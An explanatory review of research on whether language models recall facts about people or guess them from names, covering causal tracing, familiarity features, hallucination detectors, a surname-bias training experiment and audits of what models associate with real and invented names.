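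To study heuristics recall, Saynova and colleagues needed people who were not in the model's training data, so they invented them. They took German, Korean, Russian, French and Japanese names from an online name generator, along with names in the style of the fantasy game Dungeons & Dragons, and checked that none exactly matched an entry in Wikidata. When prompted for citizenship, GPT-2 XL answered Japan for Hirashima Hideyoshi, Ukraine for Serok Nuvrome and Canada for Balo Windhair. The study's filters attributed the first two answers to the person's name and the third to the wording of the prompt.

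A model can't recall a person who was invented, but it can still reach an answer in ways the filters don't catch. GPT-2 XL gave 1,771 confident answers about invented subjects that no filter could explain. It connected "Nina Schopenhauer" with philosophy and "Roch Chagnon" with anthropology, probably because of the philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer and the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon. These answers come from the name, but they don't depend on what people with that name are usually like, since most Schopenhauers are presumably not philosophers. They are closer to availability than to representativeness, because the model seems to have drawn on one famous person with the name.

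In the standard set of 1,209, the filters flagged 510 correct completions as probable heuristics. Of these, 335 showed only prompt bias, 155 showed only name bias and 20 showed both, so about two-thirds had no detected connection with a person's name. GPT-2 XL always completed one recurring sentence about the subject's religion with "Islam".

The other 175 answers make up about 85% of the 205 that the researchers could check for name bias (the paper gives 92.5%, which doesn't match its own counts). This share is weak evidence of guessing, because a top-ten list of countries is generous and most people live in a country where their name is common. A model that had memorised the nationality of someone called Giuseppe Angeli would trigger the filter just as surely as one that had guessed it. Saynova and colleagues acknowledge that their filters show only that a model may have used a heuristic.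 They also found suspicious answers that the filters missed, so the true number could be above or below 510.

### What differs inside the model

If the answer itself can't distinguish recall from a guess, the computation behind it might. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which updates an internal vector for every word or part of a word. Causal tracing is a way of finding out which of these vectors matter for an answer:

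1. The researchers run the model on a question and save all its internal vectors.
2. They run it again with random noise added to the name, so that the original answer becomes less probable.
3. They repeat the noisy run many times, each time putting back the saved vectors from one place in the model, and measure how much of the lost probability returns.

Saynova and colleagues applied this to GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models. For exact recall, the effect peaked when they restored the middle layers at the last part of the name, which brought back much of the answer's probability. Earlier researchers had found the same peak and interpreted it as the place where a model looks up what it has stored about a subject. Heuristics recall showed no such peak, and no single position was decisive. For guesswork, the late layers at the end of the question mattered most.

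When Saynova and colleagues mixed examples of recall, heuristics and guesswork in roughly equal parts, the average still showed the peak. An average over correct answers can therefore look like recall even when many of the answers came from heuristics or guesswork.

In another experiment, the researchers blocked attention, the mechanism that carries information from one word to another, between the subject and the end of the question. In GPT-2 XL this reduced the probability of a recalled answer by up to about 80%, and of a guesswork answer by about 40%. Answers that relied on the wording became more probable, as expected, since they don't need the subject. Answers that relied on a person's name became only slightly less probable. This is puzzling, because if "Japan" came from the name Hirashima Hideyoshi, blocking attention to the name should have made that answer much less probable. The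 researchers blocked nine layers at a time, so the information may have travelled through other layers, but they don't explain the small effect.

They also trained a small neural network to identify the type of answer from the causal tracing results. It was right about 73% of the time for GPT-2 XL and 78% for the smaller Llama 2 model, compared with 25% by chance. For GPT-2 XL, it misclassified 52 of 250 cases of exact recall as heuristics. The internal patterns are informative on average, but too unreliable to show how a model reached a particular answer.

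The recall examples also concern real and fairly popular subjects, while all the heuristic examples concern invented ones. The difference inside the model might therefore reflect whether the name is familiar rather than how the model produced the answer. Separating the two would require cases where a model guesses from a name it recognises.

### Whether the model recognises the name

Models have internal signals of familiarity. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found them in Google's small Gemma 2 models using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal state into many features, few of them active at once. The researchers asked the models about basketball players, films, songs and cities. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong.

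Some features were active almost exclusively on known entities or almost exclusively on unknown ones, whatever the type of entity. One was active on Michael Jordan, LeBron James and the film *12 Angry Men*. Another was active on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and a made-up player called Wilson Brown. Both parts of Wilson Brown's name are common, so the feature seems to respond to the whole name and not just to whether its parts are familiar.

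These features affect whether a model answers. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the unknown-entity feature in the chat version of the smaller Gemma 2 model, the model declined almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities and also declined a question about a well-known basketball player. The model normally declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, but it invented an answer when they strengthened the known-entity feature.

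The features also affect how much the model uses the name. Some parts of the model, called attention heads, carry a subject's attributes to the place where the answer appears. These heads attended less to unfamiliar names, and strengthening the unknown-entity feature reduced their attention to famous names too. This may partly explain why blocking attention had so little effect on the answers about invented people, although those experiments used different models. An unfamiliar name could still influence the answer, because these heads retrieve facts about an individual, and the information that a name sounds Japanese could reach the answer by another route.

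The labels are also a weakness here, because they don't reliably separate recall from guessing. Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge that a model could have guessed some attributes of an entity it knew nothing about, and two correct guesses would have been enough for the entity to count as known. That may not matter much for a study of refusals.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) investigated the internal mechanisms of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. A reader's review of the paper describes a circuit that makes the model decline to answer by default, and features for known entities that switch the circuit off. The name of the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, for example, may be familiar enough to switch it off even when the model lacks the fact in question. Recognition thus helps to explain why a model answers at all, but what it says about a person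 it barely recognises has to come from something else.

### Errors that depend little on the subject

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, measured how much a model's wrong answers depend on the person named. They blocked attention from the subject's name and measured how far the model's probabilities for the next word shifted. They called a wrong answer an "associated hallucination" if its shift was larger than the average for correct answers, and "unassociated" if it was smaller. An example of an associated hallucination is saying that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, because his name and the city often appear together. Saying that the unknown Brenda Johnston was born in Portland is an example of an unassociated one.

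Llama 3 8B answered 12,293 questions, of which it got 3,506 right. Of its errors, 1,406 were associated and 7,381 unassociated. The balance changed sharply with the popularity of the subject, measured by Wikipedia page views:

| Popularity of the subject | Correct | Associated error | Unassociated error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest group | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| Highest group | 52% | 14% | 34% |

This seems to count heavily against name-based guessing. If the names of obscure people strongly influenced the model's answers, blocking those names should have changed its probabilities a lot. But for 94% of the questions in the lowest group, the model answered wrongly and blocking the name changed its probabilities comparatively little. Other measurements also support this conclusion. At the end of the question, the model's internal vectors were more alike across unassociated errors than across correct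 answers, which suggests that they depended mainly on the question's wording. The model also spread its probability over many possible answers.

However, the study left out the questions on which a name helps most. Cheang and colleagues asked only for a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth. They excluded relations such as citizenship because a model can often guess them from surface patterns, and they did not test birthplace, the relation in the Brenda Johnston example. A spouse or birthday is hard to guess from a name, and a name may reveal a father's surname but not his first name. Even a model with a strong tendency to guess from names would therefore have had few chances to do so.

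The threshold is also high because it is the average effect of the name on correct answers, most of which concern well-known people. Many of those correct answers must fall below it, and a guess that depended moderately on the name would count as unassociated. Saynova and colleagues' results suggest this would happen often, since blocking attention barely changed the name-based answers in their experiment. The unassociated category probably combines answers that ignore the name with answers that use it only to narrow down the language or region.

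So the 94% is good evidence that models rarely have strong associations with obscure individuals, but weak evidence about their guesses of nationality or native language. Testing those guesses would require repeating the experiment with those relations and a lower threshold.

Cheang and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish errors from correct answers using Llama 3's internal state. The classifiers scored between 0.91 and 0.93 for unassociated errors but only 0.58 to 0.69 for associated ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Name-based guesses would therefore be fairly easy to detect if they resemble unassociated errors inside the model, but hard to detect if they resemble recall.

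### Relations that invite an answer

The type of question affects whether a model will answer about someone or something that doesn't exist. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, tested four open models of seven or eight billion parameters on 15 relations, with 200 invented subjects for each. Because the subjects were invented, the right response was always to decline. But one model answered that Tedoso Hall is in the United States, and one answered that the star Bolo-03459 belongs to the constellation Scorpius.

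Their explanation concerns how easily a model can compute some answer to the question. For each relation, they took real pairs, such as landmarks and their countries, and extracted the model's internal vectors for the subject (*s*) and the answer (*o*). Using three-quarters of the pairs, they fitted one formula for the whole relation:

ô = W*s* + *b*

Here W is a table of weights, *b* is a fixed vector, and ô is the predicted vector for the answer. They then tested the formula on the remaining pairs. The linearity of a relation is the average of

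cos(ô, *o*) − cos(*s*, *o*)

where the cosine is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. A high score means that the formula brings the subject's vector much closer to the direction of the right answer. The country of a landmark scored 0.94 and the constellation of a star 0.92, but the chief executive of a company scored only 0.62.

A formula of this kind gives a result for any vector, even that of an invented landmark, and the result is likely to fall in the region where the model represents countries. The model then has a plausible answer even without information about Tedoso Hall. There is no comparable shortcut from a company to its chief executive, because the answer depends on the particular company. Lu and colleagues therefore expected models to answer more often when a relation was more linear. Across the 15 relations, the correlation between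 linearity and the share of invented answers ranged from 0.58 to 0.84, depending on the model.

The researchers point out that this correlation doesn't establish the mechanism. It might partly reflect how many answers are possible, since a question with only a few common answers is easier to guess. Linearity remained a significant predictor under five of six controls for the range of answers, but not when they controlled for the effective number of answers alone. An even simpler formula, which adds the same vector to every subject, gave correlations almost as high (0.57 to 0.81). The correlation may arise just because plausible answers lie close together and are easy to reach.

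The result therefore shows how readily a model answers, but not whether the name determines which answer it gives. The invented names were poorly suited to testing that, because Lu and colleagues had removed name parts with strong unintended associations. They also left out native language, the relation in the Ceccaldi example, because they would have had to assign languages to made-up people.

Their examples with real subjects are more suggestive. One model answered that Nike makes the iISO flash shoe, a mount for attaching a flash to a camera. One answered that the violinist Yehudi Menuhin's father was Salomon Menuhin, of whom there is no public record. In both cases the answer seems to come from a word in the name. About 81% of the models' 13,960 wrong answers about real subjects were plausible answers of the right type, such as the wrong country in reply to a question about a country.

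How often models invent answers also depends heavily on the instructions. In the main experiment, models were told to reply with a single short phrase. Without that instruction, Llama 3.1 8B invented only a handful of answers, and when the instructions allowed "I don't know" as a reply, most of the models invented almost none. *PhantomBench*, which has more than 60,000 non-existent terms and entities, found average hallucination rates as high as 86.7% across 23 models. Even frontier models often failed to abstain, especially when a question presupposed that its subject existed, as a question about an unknown person's birthplace does.

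### Comparing names that differ in one respect

A better way to separate memory of a person from the cues in a name is to vary one while holding the other constant. In *When the Text Is Silent*, Wang and Song (2026) did this for 995 of the most viewed people on English Wikipedia. They matched each famous name with up to four others: one with the same first name, one with the same surname, one that differed by a single edit, and an unrelated name that suggested the same region and gender. They excluded names that belonged to other notable people.

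Each name appeared in an identical short text, such as one about someone who had joined a community choir. The models had to label the person's occupation, age, country and gender using only the text, and to reply that they couldn't tell if the text didn't give the answer. GPT-5.6 Luna gave the famous person's real occupation 17.0 percentage points more often for the famous name than for the unrelated one. The gap was 14.9 points for age and 6.8 for country. These gaps appeared only for people the model recognised, and 98.6% of these unsupported labels were true of the famous person.

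The unrelated name suggests the same region, so a guess based on how the name sounds should be about as likely for both names. The extra 6.8 points for country therefore came from memory. Researchers could use the same design to measure name-based guessing by looking only at the obscure names and comparing the countries a model assigns to names from different regions.

Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, isolated recall by choosing which facts counted rather than which names to use. They asked 36 models about 4,685 people and things, and gave credit only for specific, correct facts that a model could not have guessed. Nationality didn't count, nor did an employer that could be inferred from the name. Invented people scored 0.02 or less on a scale from 0 to 1, so the method almost completely excludes lucky guesses. Invented academic papers scored 0.06, because a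 descriptive title reveals some of the content.

By this strict standard, models recognise few people outside public life. Gold medallists at the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 0.12, so about four of the 36 models recognised a typical medallist. Published researchers scored 0.40. But Li and Shi, like Cheang and colleagues, achieve this precision by leaving out the facts that a name suggests. The cleanest measures of recall therefore provide the least evidence about nationality, birthplace and language, where a stereotype would have the most influence.

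Changing the name can also change what a model recalls, which is a drawback. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test in which models had to give the same fact about an entity under different names, taken from Wikipedia's redirects. Accuracy depended both on how common the name was and on how often the entity appeared under any name. A model may therefore answer differently under a less familiar name because it failed to retrieve the fact, even if neither name suggests an answer. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a model on artificial surnames, as in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025), because they then control which facts the model sees and what each name predicts.

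## A model trained on surnames that predict birthplace or employer

In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Shaowen Wang, Yiqi Dong and colleagues invented people whose surnames predicted facts about them, and trained models on their biographies. The models learned to answer from the surname, and the usual methods of detecting hallucinations worked less well when surnames predicted the facts more strongly. However, many of the answers the researchers counted as hallucinations would have been good guesses.

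### Twenty thousand invented people

The researchers generated profiles for 20,000 people, each with a first name, middle name, surname and six attributes: date of birth, birth city, university, field of study, employer and employer's city. Gracie Tessa Howell, for example, was born in Camden, New Jersey, studied biomedical engineering and works at UnitedHealth Group.

The training text described 10,000 of these people, each in 50 differently worded biographies, and the models went through it four times. The models then learned to answer questions from examples about 5,000 of these known people, which left the other 5,000 for testing recall. The remaining 10,000 people were unknown to the models.

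A number called ρ, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly surnames predict attributes. With probability ρ, a person gets the attribute assigned to their surname. For example, the birthplace assigned to Howell might be Camden. Otherwise, the attribute is a random draw from all possible values. When ρ is 0, the surname carries no information about the attribute, and when ρ is 0.9, it determines the attribute for about nine people in ten.

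Most of the models were small networks similar to GPT-2, trained from scratch. The researchers also continued training SmolLM2-1.7B, an existing open model, on a mix of ordinary web text and the invented biographies.

### What changed as the link grew stronger

As ρ rose, the models' answers about people absent from their training text increasingly matched the value assigned to the surname. The models had no information about these individuals, so they were clearly guessing from the name.

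The researchers tested five hallucination detectors. Three use the model's probabilities, on the assumption that these are more spread out when the model is uncertain. One uses attention patterns, and one is a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to the model's internal state. Some of the detectors worked well when ρ was 0, but their performance fell sharply as ρ approached 0.9. The same happened with SmolLM2.

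Refusal training, which teaches a model to reply "I don't know" to some questions, also became less effective as ρ increased. The models refused fewer questions about unknown people. They also answered fewer questions about known people correctly, almost always because they refused, so they had become worse at telling the two groups apart. The "I don't know" examples used in training were about unknown people whose names came from the same distribution as those of the known people, so that the models could not just learn to refuse certain names. Learning to refuse questions about one attribute also did little to teach the models to refuse questions about others.

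The models rarely gave wrong answers about known people, which is evidence against the strongest form of stereotyping, where a model answers from the surname even when it has read otherwise. When ρ is 0.9, roughly one known person in ten has an attribute that contradicts their surname, and such a model would get these people wrong. The tested models may have remembered the exceptions or refused to answer about them. Separate results for people who break the surname rule would show which.

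Larger models did no better. Between about 100 million and one billion parameters, recall and refusal both deteriorated as ρ rose, whatever the size.

### How often the surname guess is right

The researchers generated all 20,000 profiles in the same way, so unknown people should follow the surname rule as often as known people. If an attribute has k possible values, the surname's value is right whenever the rule applies, and also when the rule doesn't apply but the random draw happens to give the same value:

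P(surname guess is right) = ρ + (1 − ρ)/k

The number of possible values hardly matters once the link is strong.

| ρ | Surname guess right, 10 possible values | Surname guess right, 100 possible values |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1% |
| 0.3 | 37% | 31% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 51% |
| 0.7 | 73% | 70% |
| 0.9 | 91% | 90% |

When ρ is 0.9, a model that assigns 90% probability to the birthplace or employer that the surname predicts is therefore calibrated, even though it has memorized nothing about the person.

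The experiment also has no differences in base rate for the language models to neglect. The random draws make every value equally likely, and if the surnames are spread evenly over the values, each value is about equally common in the population. Guessing by representativeness then gives the same answer as weighing the cue against the base rate, and only the confidence would differ. In the model of Bordalo and colleagues, with 100 possible values and ρ at 0.9, a distortion of θ = 0.1 would raise the probability of the surname's value from 90% to about 95%, and θ = 0.5 would raise it above 99%. Comparing the language models' confidence with the formula would reveal this exaggeration, but the researchers instead compared confidence about unknown people with confidence about known ones.

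The share of answers that match the surname can't settle the matter either, because greedy decoding would bring it close to 100% even if the model assigned a probability of only 50% to the birthplace or employer that the surname predicts.

### Remembered or true

What the detectors failed to do depends on how the researchers built their tests. For the models trained from scratch, they created 2,000 new people by changing the middle names of 2,000 known ones, so that Gracie Tessa Howell might become Gracie Anna Howell. They then asked for everyone's birthplace. The researchers labelled every answer about the new people a hallucination, although these people had no birthplace that an answer could match or contradict.

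The detectors therefore failed to separate people the model had read about from people it hadn't, but the test could not show whether they would separate true answers from false ones. The altered names also complicate the result, since a model might confuse the new Howell with the original and repeat the original's birthplace. The SmolLM2 test avoided this problem by using random people absent from the training text, and detection still became harder.

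Suppose, for example, that a model answers correctly about 1,000 known people and guesses from the surname for 1,000 unknown people. If ρ is 0.9, about 900 of those guesses are right and 100 are wrong. A detector that perfectly recognises unknown people would score 1 under the researchers' labels. The score is the probability that the detector rates a random hallucination as more suspicious than a random correct answer, so 0.5 is chance. If only false answers counted as hallucinations, the same detector would score about 0.76, because it would give the 900 correct guesses the same rating as the 100 wrong ones.

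No detector could do better using only the model and the question, because nothing in the names distinguishes the 100 wrong guesses from the 900 right ones. When ρ is 0 and there are 100 possible values, the same detector would score above 0.99, but the model would be wrong about 990 of the 1,000 unknown people. A stronger link makes errors much rarer but harder to identify individually.

This arithmetic also explains much of the decline in the performance of detectors that use probabilities. With 100 possible values, a calibrated model would be about 99 percentage points less confident about unknown people than about known ones when ρ is 0, but only about 10 when ρ is 0.9.

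It doesn't explain why the linear probe got worse, because a model could in principle still record internally whether it had seen a name before. The models may also have been using the surname to answer about known people. When ρ is 0.9, that would give the right answer for nine in ten of them, so there is less to gain from storing each person's birthplace separately. Known and unknown people would then look alike inside the model because it was processing them the same way. Testing the probe only on known people whose surnames predict the wrong birthplace would help check this.

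So the detectors become less useful as ρ rises. An employer or journalist who asks about a particular Howell needs to know whether the answer comes from information about her or is guessed from her surname, even if such guesses are usually right.

### The theorem about confidence

The researchers also give a mathematical argument that a model's confidence can't be used to detect guesses of this kind. They replace people with points on a sphere and give each point one of two labels. In some regions, a point's position predicts its label 99% of the time, much as a surname ending in "-kov" suggests a Russian birthplace. Elsewhere the two labels are equally likely, so a model can only learn a point's label by memorising it.

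The model in the proof is kernel regression, which predicts a new point's label by combining the labels of the training points, usually giving the most weight to those nearby. The researchers apply the result to language models because very wide neural networks behave approximately like kernel regression. Labels are +1 or −1, and a prediction's distance from zero counts as its confidence.

The theorem concerns models that fit every training point exactly and still predict new points well. With enough training data, and under some technical conditions, such a model's average confidence on new points approaches at least 0.98 in the predictable regions and zero in the others. Any fixed confidence threshold below 0.98 will therefore accept confident predictions about points the model has never seen.

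The researchers show that two alternatives fail in other ways. If a penalty keeps the model's predictions smooth, the model does not fit the coin-toss labels and so fails to memorise facts it needed. If each training point influences only the area immediately around it, the model memorises every point and assigns almost no confidence to anything new. This makes detection trivial, but the model learns nothing it can apply to a new case.

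The average label in a predictable region is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × −1 = 0.98, so a good statistician would also predict 0.98. The confident guesses in these regions are right 99% of the time. The theorem proves that a model that generalises well can't use confidence to show which points it has seen, but it gives no reason to think that the confidence is too high.

The theorem also defines ρ differently from the experiment. In the experiment, ρ is the reliability of the link, while in the theorem it is roughly the share of points in predictable regions, where the link is always 99% reliable. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a weak link that a model treats as strong, which is what would count as representativeness.

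### Separating what is true from what a model has seen

Hron, Culp and colleagues (2024) distinguished more carefully between what is true and what a model was trained on. In *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph*, they trained models on facts from a structured database and kept all the facts about a subject in the same part of the data. Otherwise, they might have labelled a correct deduction, such as someone's age worked out from their date of birth, as a hallucination.

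The best of these models were wrong half the time or slightly more about subjects missing from their training data. Many of their answers about these subjects were therefore right, so counting them all as hallucinations would have roughly doubled the measured error rate.

Hron and colleagues found that larger models made fewer mistakes about facts they had seen, but that the remaining mistakes were harder to detect. Some of the apparent difficulty may come from their measure, the area under a precision-recall curve, which tends to fall when errors become rarer.

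Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026) give a mathematical theory of the distinction in *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*. They divide what a model retains from its training data into three parts: general rules, individual facts that the rules can't supply, and a record of which examples were in the data. In their theory, a statement the model has never seen may still be true, because it may follow from the rules.

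All three parts draw on the same limited capacity. If the model accepts every true individual fact, and true facts are a tiny share of the plausible claims, then

false claims accepted ≥ exp(−(C − R − M)/n)

Here C is the most information the model can retain about its training data, R is the minimum needed for the rules, M is the minimum needed for the record of examples, and n is the number of individual facts. Information is measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). With seven nats available per fact and none used for the rules or the record, the model must accept at least 0.09% of false claims. If the rules use two nats per fact, the minimum rises to 0.67%.

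Xu and colleagues tested the idea with invented family-style relations, in which a rule might be that a father's mother is a grandmother. At a fixed model size, adding rules led to more false claims about individual facts, but larger models handled the added rules better.

This result can be reconciled with the surname experiment, where size made no difference. The false claims in this test concerned facts in the model's training text, so more capacity could help it store them. The models in the surname experiment had no stored facts about the unknown people, and more capacity cannot supply a birthplace that the training text leaves out. Size could have helped with the known people, but the models lost accuracy on them by refusing to answer, and a larger model can still be bad at recognising when it has stored a fact.

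### Group patterns before individual facts

Models learn what is common in a population before they learn about the people in it. In *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues followed small models as they trained on invented biographies with much the same attributes as those in the surname experiment. The models learned in three stages.

1. The model quickly learned how common each value was, such as how often each city occurred as a birthplace.
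2. Its performance then stopped improving for a long time, at the best level possible without any information about individuals.
3. Finally, it began to connect particular people with their own attributes.

The length of the middle stage was almost proportional to the number of people in the population. During this stage, the models developed the attention patterns that carry information from a name to the answer. When Zucchet and colleagues gave a new model the attention patterns of one that had already passed through this stage, the delay disappeared.

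*Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2024) shows the same order in a much simpler simulation. A small model with 16 subjects and four relations at first assigned all answers roughly equal probability. It then gave answers that suited the relation regardless of the subject, and only later learned the right answer for each subject. The researchers call the intermediate stage "hallucination" when describing a similar model.

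This order suggests why a model is likely to give a group-level answer about an obscure person. The group pattern recurs in everybody's biography, while the individual fact appears only in that person's. Zucchet and colleagues also varied how often each person appeared. When some people appeared more often than others, the overall delay was shorter, but the model took longest to learn about the rarest people.

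A surname pattern would presumably come between the two, since a surname recurs more often than a full name and less often than a city. Neither study tested this. Zucchet and colleagues drew every attribute independently of the name. In the surname experiment, each person appeared either about 200 times or not at all, so no one was mentioned only rarely.

As soon as the models began to learn about individuals, they also became overconfident about people they had never seen, though less confident than about people they had seen. Birthplaces were drawn from a list of 800 cities, independently of names, so no guess about a stranger's birthplace could be right more than about one time in 800. A stereotype can't explain the overconfidence, because the names predicted nothing.

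The same cause could explain some of the confidence in the surname experiment. A model might be 90% confident because it has correctly learned how reliable surnames are, or because learning about known people has made it overconfident about strangers in general. Comparing its confidence with the formula at several values of ρ would help distinguish these explanations.

Adding the missing people later can also erase facts the model has already learned. When Zucchet and colleagues continued training models on new individuals, the models lost much of what they had learned about the old ones within a few hundred steps, before learning much about the new ones. Mixing in some of the old biographies only partly prevented the loss.

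### Real questions and shared articles

Wang, Dong and colleagues looked for a similar effect in four models trained on real text: GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and the smaller open models GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct. They used SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions that SimpleQA Verified is based on. Real text has no known ρ, so they measured how often the people and things in a question appear in the same Wikipedia articles as those in the model's answer.

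They asked each question ten times and took the most common answer. A language model then picked out the entities in the question and answer, and the researchers calculated

J = articles that mention both / articles that mention either

They sorted the questions into five groups by J. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3, which they could reach only through an online interface, they measured the model's stated confidence on a scale from 1 to 5 and how many of its ten answers agreed. Both measures rose with J. On the open models, the five detectors from the surname experiment got steadily worse as J rose, and most were barely better than chance in the highest group.

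*When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* presents this as evidence that strong associations make models more confident in wrong answers. But the paper doesn't make clear whether the confidence results cover only wrong answers. If they include correct ones, confidence may have risen partly because the models were right more often when the question and answer were closely connected.

The detector results on SimpleQA are easier to interpret because its questions have correct answers, so a hallucination there is a false answer. The results also agree with those of Cheang and colleagues, who tried to identify Llama 3's errors from the probability of the answer. Their method scored 0.86 on errors that depended little on the subject's name and 0.49, no better than chance, on errors that depended on it strongly.

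But an association between two particular things only loosely resembles a stereotype. Saying that Barack Obama was born in Chicago is a mistake that doesn't depend on what people called Obama are usually like. Such errors are also rare for obscure people, so a high value of J may be weak evidence about how models treat them.

J can also be very low when a model answers from a stereotype. Saynova and colleagues asked GPT-2 XL for the citizenship of Hirashima Hideyoshi, an invented person, and it answered Japan. J is zero because no article mentions him, although the answer seems to come entirely from the sound of his name.

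Questions about nationality would score low even for real people. If 50 articles mention Daniel Ceccaldi, 400,000 mention Italy and 20 mention both, J is about 0.00005, because Italy appears in so many other articles. A little-known scientist who appears in 10 articles and a minor prize that appears in 12, with 8 in common, would score 0.57. The measure gives high scores to pairs of rare things that nearly always appear together, often because they have a real connection.

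A closer equivalent of ρ would leave out the individual and measure how often other people with the same surname appear with the country the model names, compared with how often people in general appear with it.

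## What models say about real people from their names

In the surname experiment, the researchers decided how much a surname revealed, but with real names this has to be measured. Real names reveal a good deal about nationality and native language, and models use this information. Some older summarising programs even gave a person a nationality that suited the name when the article stated a different one.

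### How much a name reveals

Ming, Shi and Hu (2026), in *NameBERT*, gave GPT-5 about 4,000 full names, up to 50 from each of 99 countries, and asked it to pick each person's country from the name alone. GPT-5 was right 58.6% of the time, GPT-4o 54.4% and Claude 3.5 46.5%. Random guessing among the 99 countries would have scored about 1%.

Merging the countries into 39 groups raised GPT-5's accuracy to 75.3%, and merging them into 12 groups raised it to 79.1%. Many of its errors therefore came from confusing countries where people have similar names. For example, there are people called Andrey Ivanov in both Russia and Ukraine, and a model can't tell from the name alone which country one of them is from.

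The nationality labels are imperfect. Ming and colleagues took the names from a database of academic papers and used the country in each author's affiliation as the nationality. They left out authors with affiliations in several countries, but a Chinese researcher who has only published from a German university still counts as German. They also had GPT-4o check a sample of the labels. It accepted 84% overall, ranging from about 95% for East Asian countries to about 60% for African ones. A rejected label may still be correct, because for countries with distinctive names, GPT-4o accepted only names that were clearly characteristic of the country.

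Wrong labels probably make GPT-5's score too low as a measure of what it can infer. But the names belong to published researchers, and GPT-5 may have recognised some of them, which would make the score too high. *Nationality and Region Prediction from Names* (2026) points out that migration and international marriages weaken the link between names and nationality, so perfect accuracy is impossible in any case.

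Language models tend to predict nationality from names better than smaller, specialised networks do. *Who Does This Name Remind You of?* (2026) cites research that attributes the difference to the language models' knowledge of the world, and proposes predicting nationality from the people a model associates with a name. That method would be closer to the availability heuristic than to the representativeness heuristic.

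Ming and colleagues trained a small classifier on the names in their data, and it makes a sound guess about "Y. Wang". That name appears in 14 countries in the data, with 56.5% of the entries in China, and the classifier answers "China" with 55.3% confidence, which is about right. Ming and colleagues didn't compare GPT-5's confidence with its accuracy in this way. Their test of GPT-5 also couldn't show whether the model neglects base rates, because the test had roughly equal numbers of names from each country.

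### An audit of people who are not famous

*What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?* (Staufer and Morehouse, 2026) tested eight models on 100 public figures and 100 invented people, then GPT-4o on 303 residents of the European Union. The tests covered 50 features, including native language, eye colour, occupation and phone number.

Commercial models don't let outsiders measure the probability of any sentence they choose, so the researchers used an indirect method:

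1. They wrote an unfinished sentence, such as "Harry Potter's residence is", and added the first two letters of a possible answer. For Hogwarts, these were "Ho".
2. They told the model that the last word was a fragment and asked it to return only the corrected word.
3. They did this with the first two letters of the true answer and with 20 random two-letter fragments, using up to five wordings of the sentence.
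4. They ranked the model's answers, mainly by how often each one appeared.

For a feature with one true answer and five wordings, that makes 105 queries, five of which contain the first two letters of the true answer. The random fragments give other answers a chance to be selected, but the queries always include a hint to the true one. The paper reports no GPT-4o results without that hint.

A comparison on the small open model Llama 3.1 8B suggests that results for some features depend heavily on the method. An earlier version, which scores complete sentences and gives no hint, counted a public figure's sex or gender as memorised in 6% of tests, while the two-letter version counted it in 54%. For birthplaces, the share fell from 77% to 42%. The two versions also differ in other ways, so the hint may not explain the whole gap in results.

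Staufer and Morehouse also report a confidence score, which measures how consistent the answers are and is high when one answer dominates. It does not measure the model's stated confidence or its chance of being right.

#### Public figures and invented names

GPT-4o did well on many facts about public figures. Its precision, the share of its selected answers that were right, was 0.99 for sex or gender, 0.92 for native language, 0.89 for citizenship and 0.75 for the name of a spouse. A spouse's name is hard to guess even with two letters as a hint, so GPT-4o probably recalled many of those names. Precision was only 0.13 for handedness, 0.11 for step-parents and 0.01 for net worth.

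The researchers treat dates of birth as particularly good evidence of memorisation, because the chance of guessing a full date is tiny. GPT-4o's precision on dates of birth was 0.83, but the method often cut dates short, and the scoring accepted answers that were sufficiently similar to the true date. The detailed results also list a recall of zero for the same dates, which is hard to reconcile with such high precision. It is therefore unclear how many complete dates GPT-4o produced.

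Most models answered less consistently about invented people but still favoured certain answers. The exception was Ministral 8B, which spread its answers almost evenly. Several others repeatedly gave "ambidextrous" for handedness and "+1" for a phone number. A follow-up paper, *Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits* (Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues, 2026), reports that confident errors of this kind were most evident for invented names.

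These look like defaults unrelated to the name, though the method may have encouraged some of them. More than half of the possible random fragments begin with a vowel, which suits "ambidextrous" better than "left" or "right".

The invented names are also a poor test of whether models guess from names, because the researchers combined first names and surnames from different origins to avoid matching real people. A Polish first name with a Portuguese surname gives conflicting cues about nationality. A model might well give inconsistent answers about that name and still confidently guess the nationality of someone whose whole name is typically Polish.

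#### Which features GPT-4o got right

The 303 participants lived in 19 EU countries, with the largest groups in Portugal (19%), Poland (16%) and Italy (16%). Their average age was 33, and most were male (62%) and White (89%). Each person picked three features, entered the true answers and judged whether GPT-4o's top answer was right. Across all features, 45% of its top answers were right.

GPT-4o was right at least 60% of the time on 11 of the 50 features. Two of those results come from very few people. GPT-4o was right for seven of eight participants on the number of people they had killed, and for two of three on awards received. The other nine features were sex or gender (94%), sexual orientation (84%), native language (77%), eye colour (72%), hair colour (72%), facial hair (71%), languages spoken (63%), citizenship (62%) and place of education (60%, from ten people).

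It failed on most facts specific to an individual. It got none of 47 heights right, two of 45 dates of birth and two of 30 occupations. It was also wrong about every sibling's name, father's name, medical condition and phone number that participants tested, though they tested at most ten of each.

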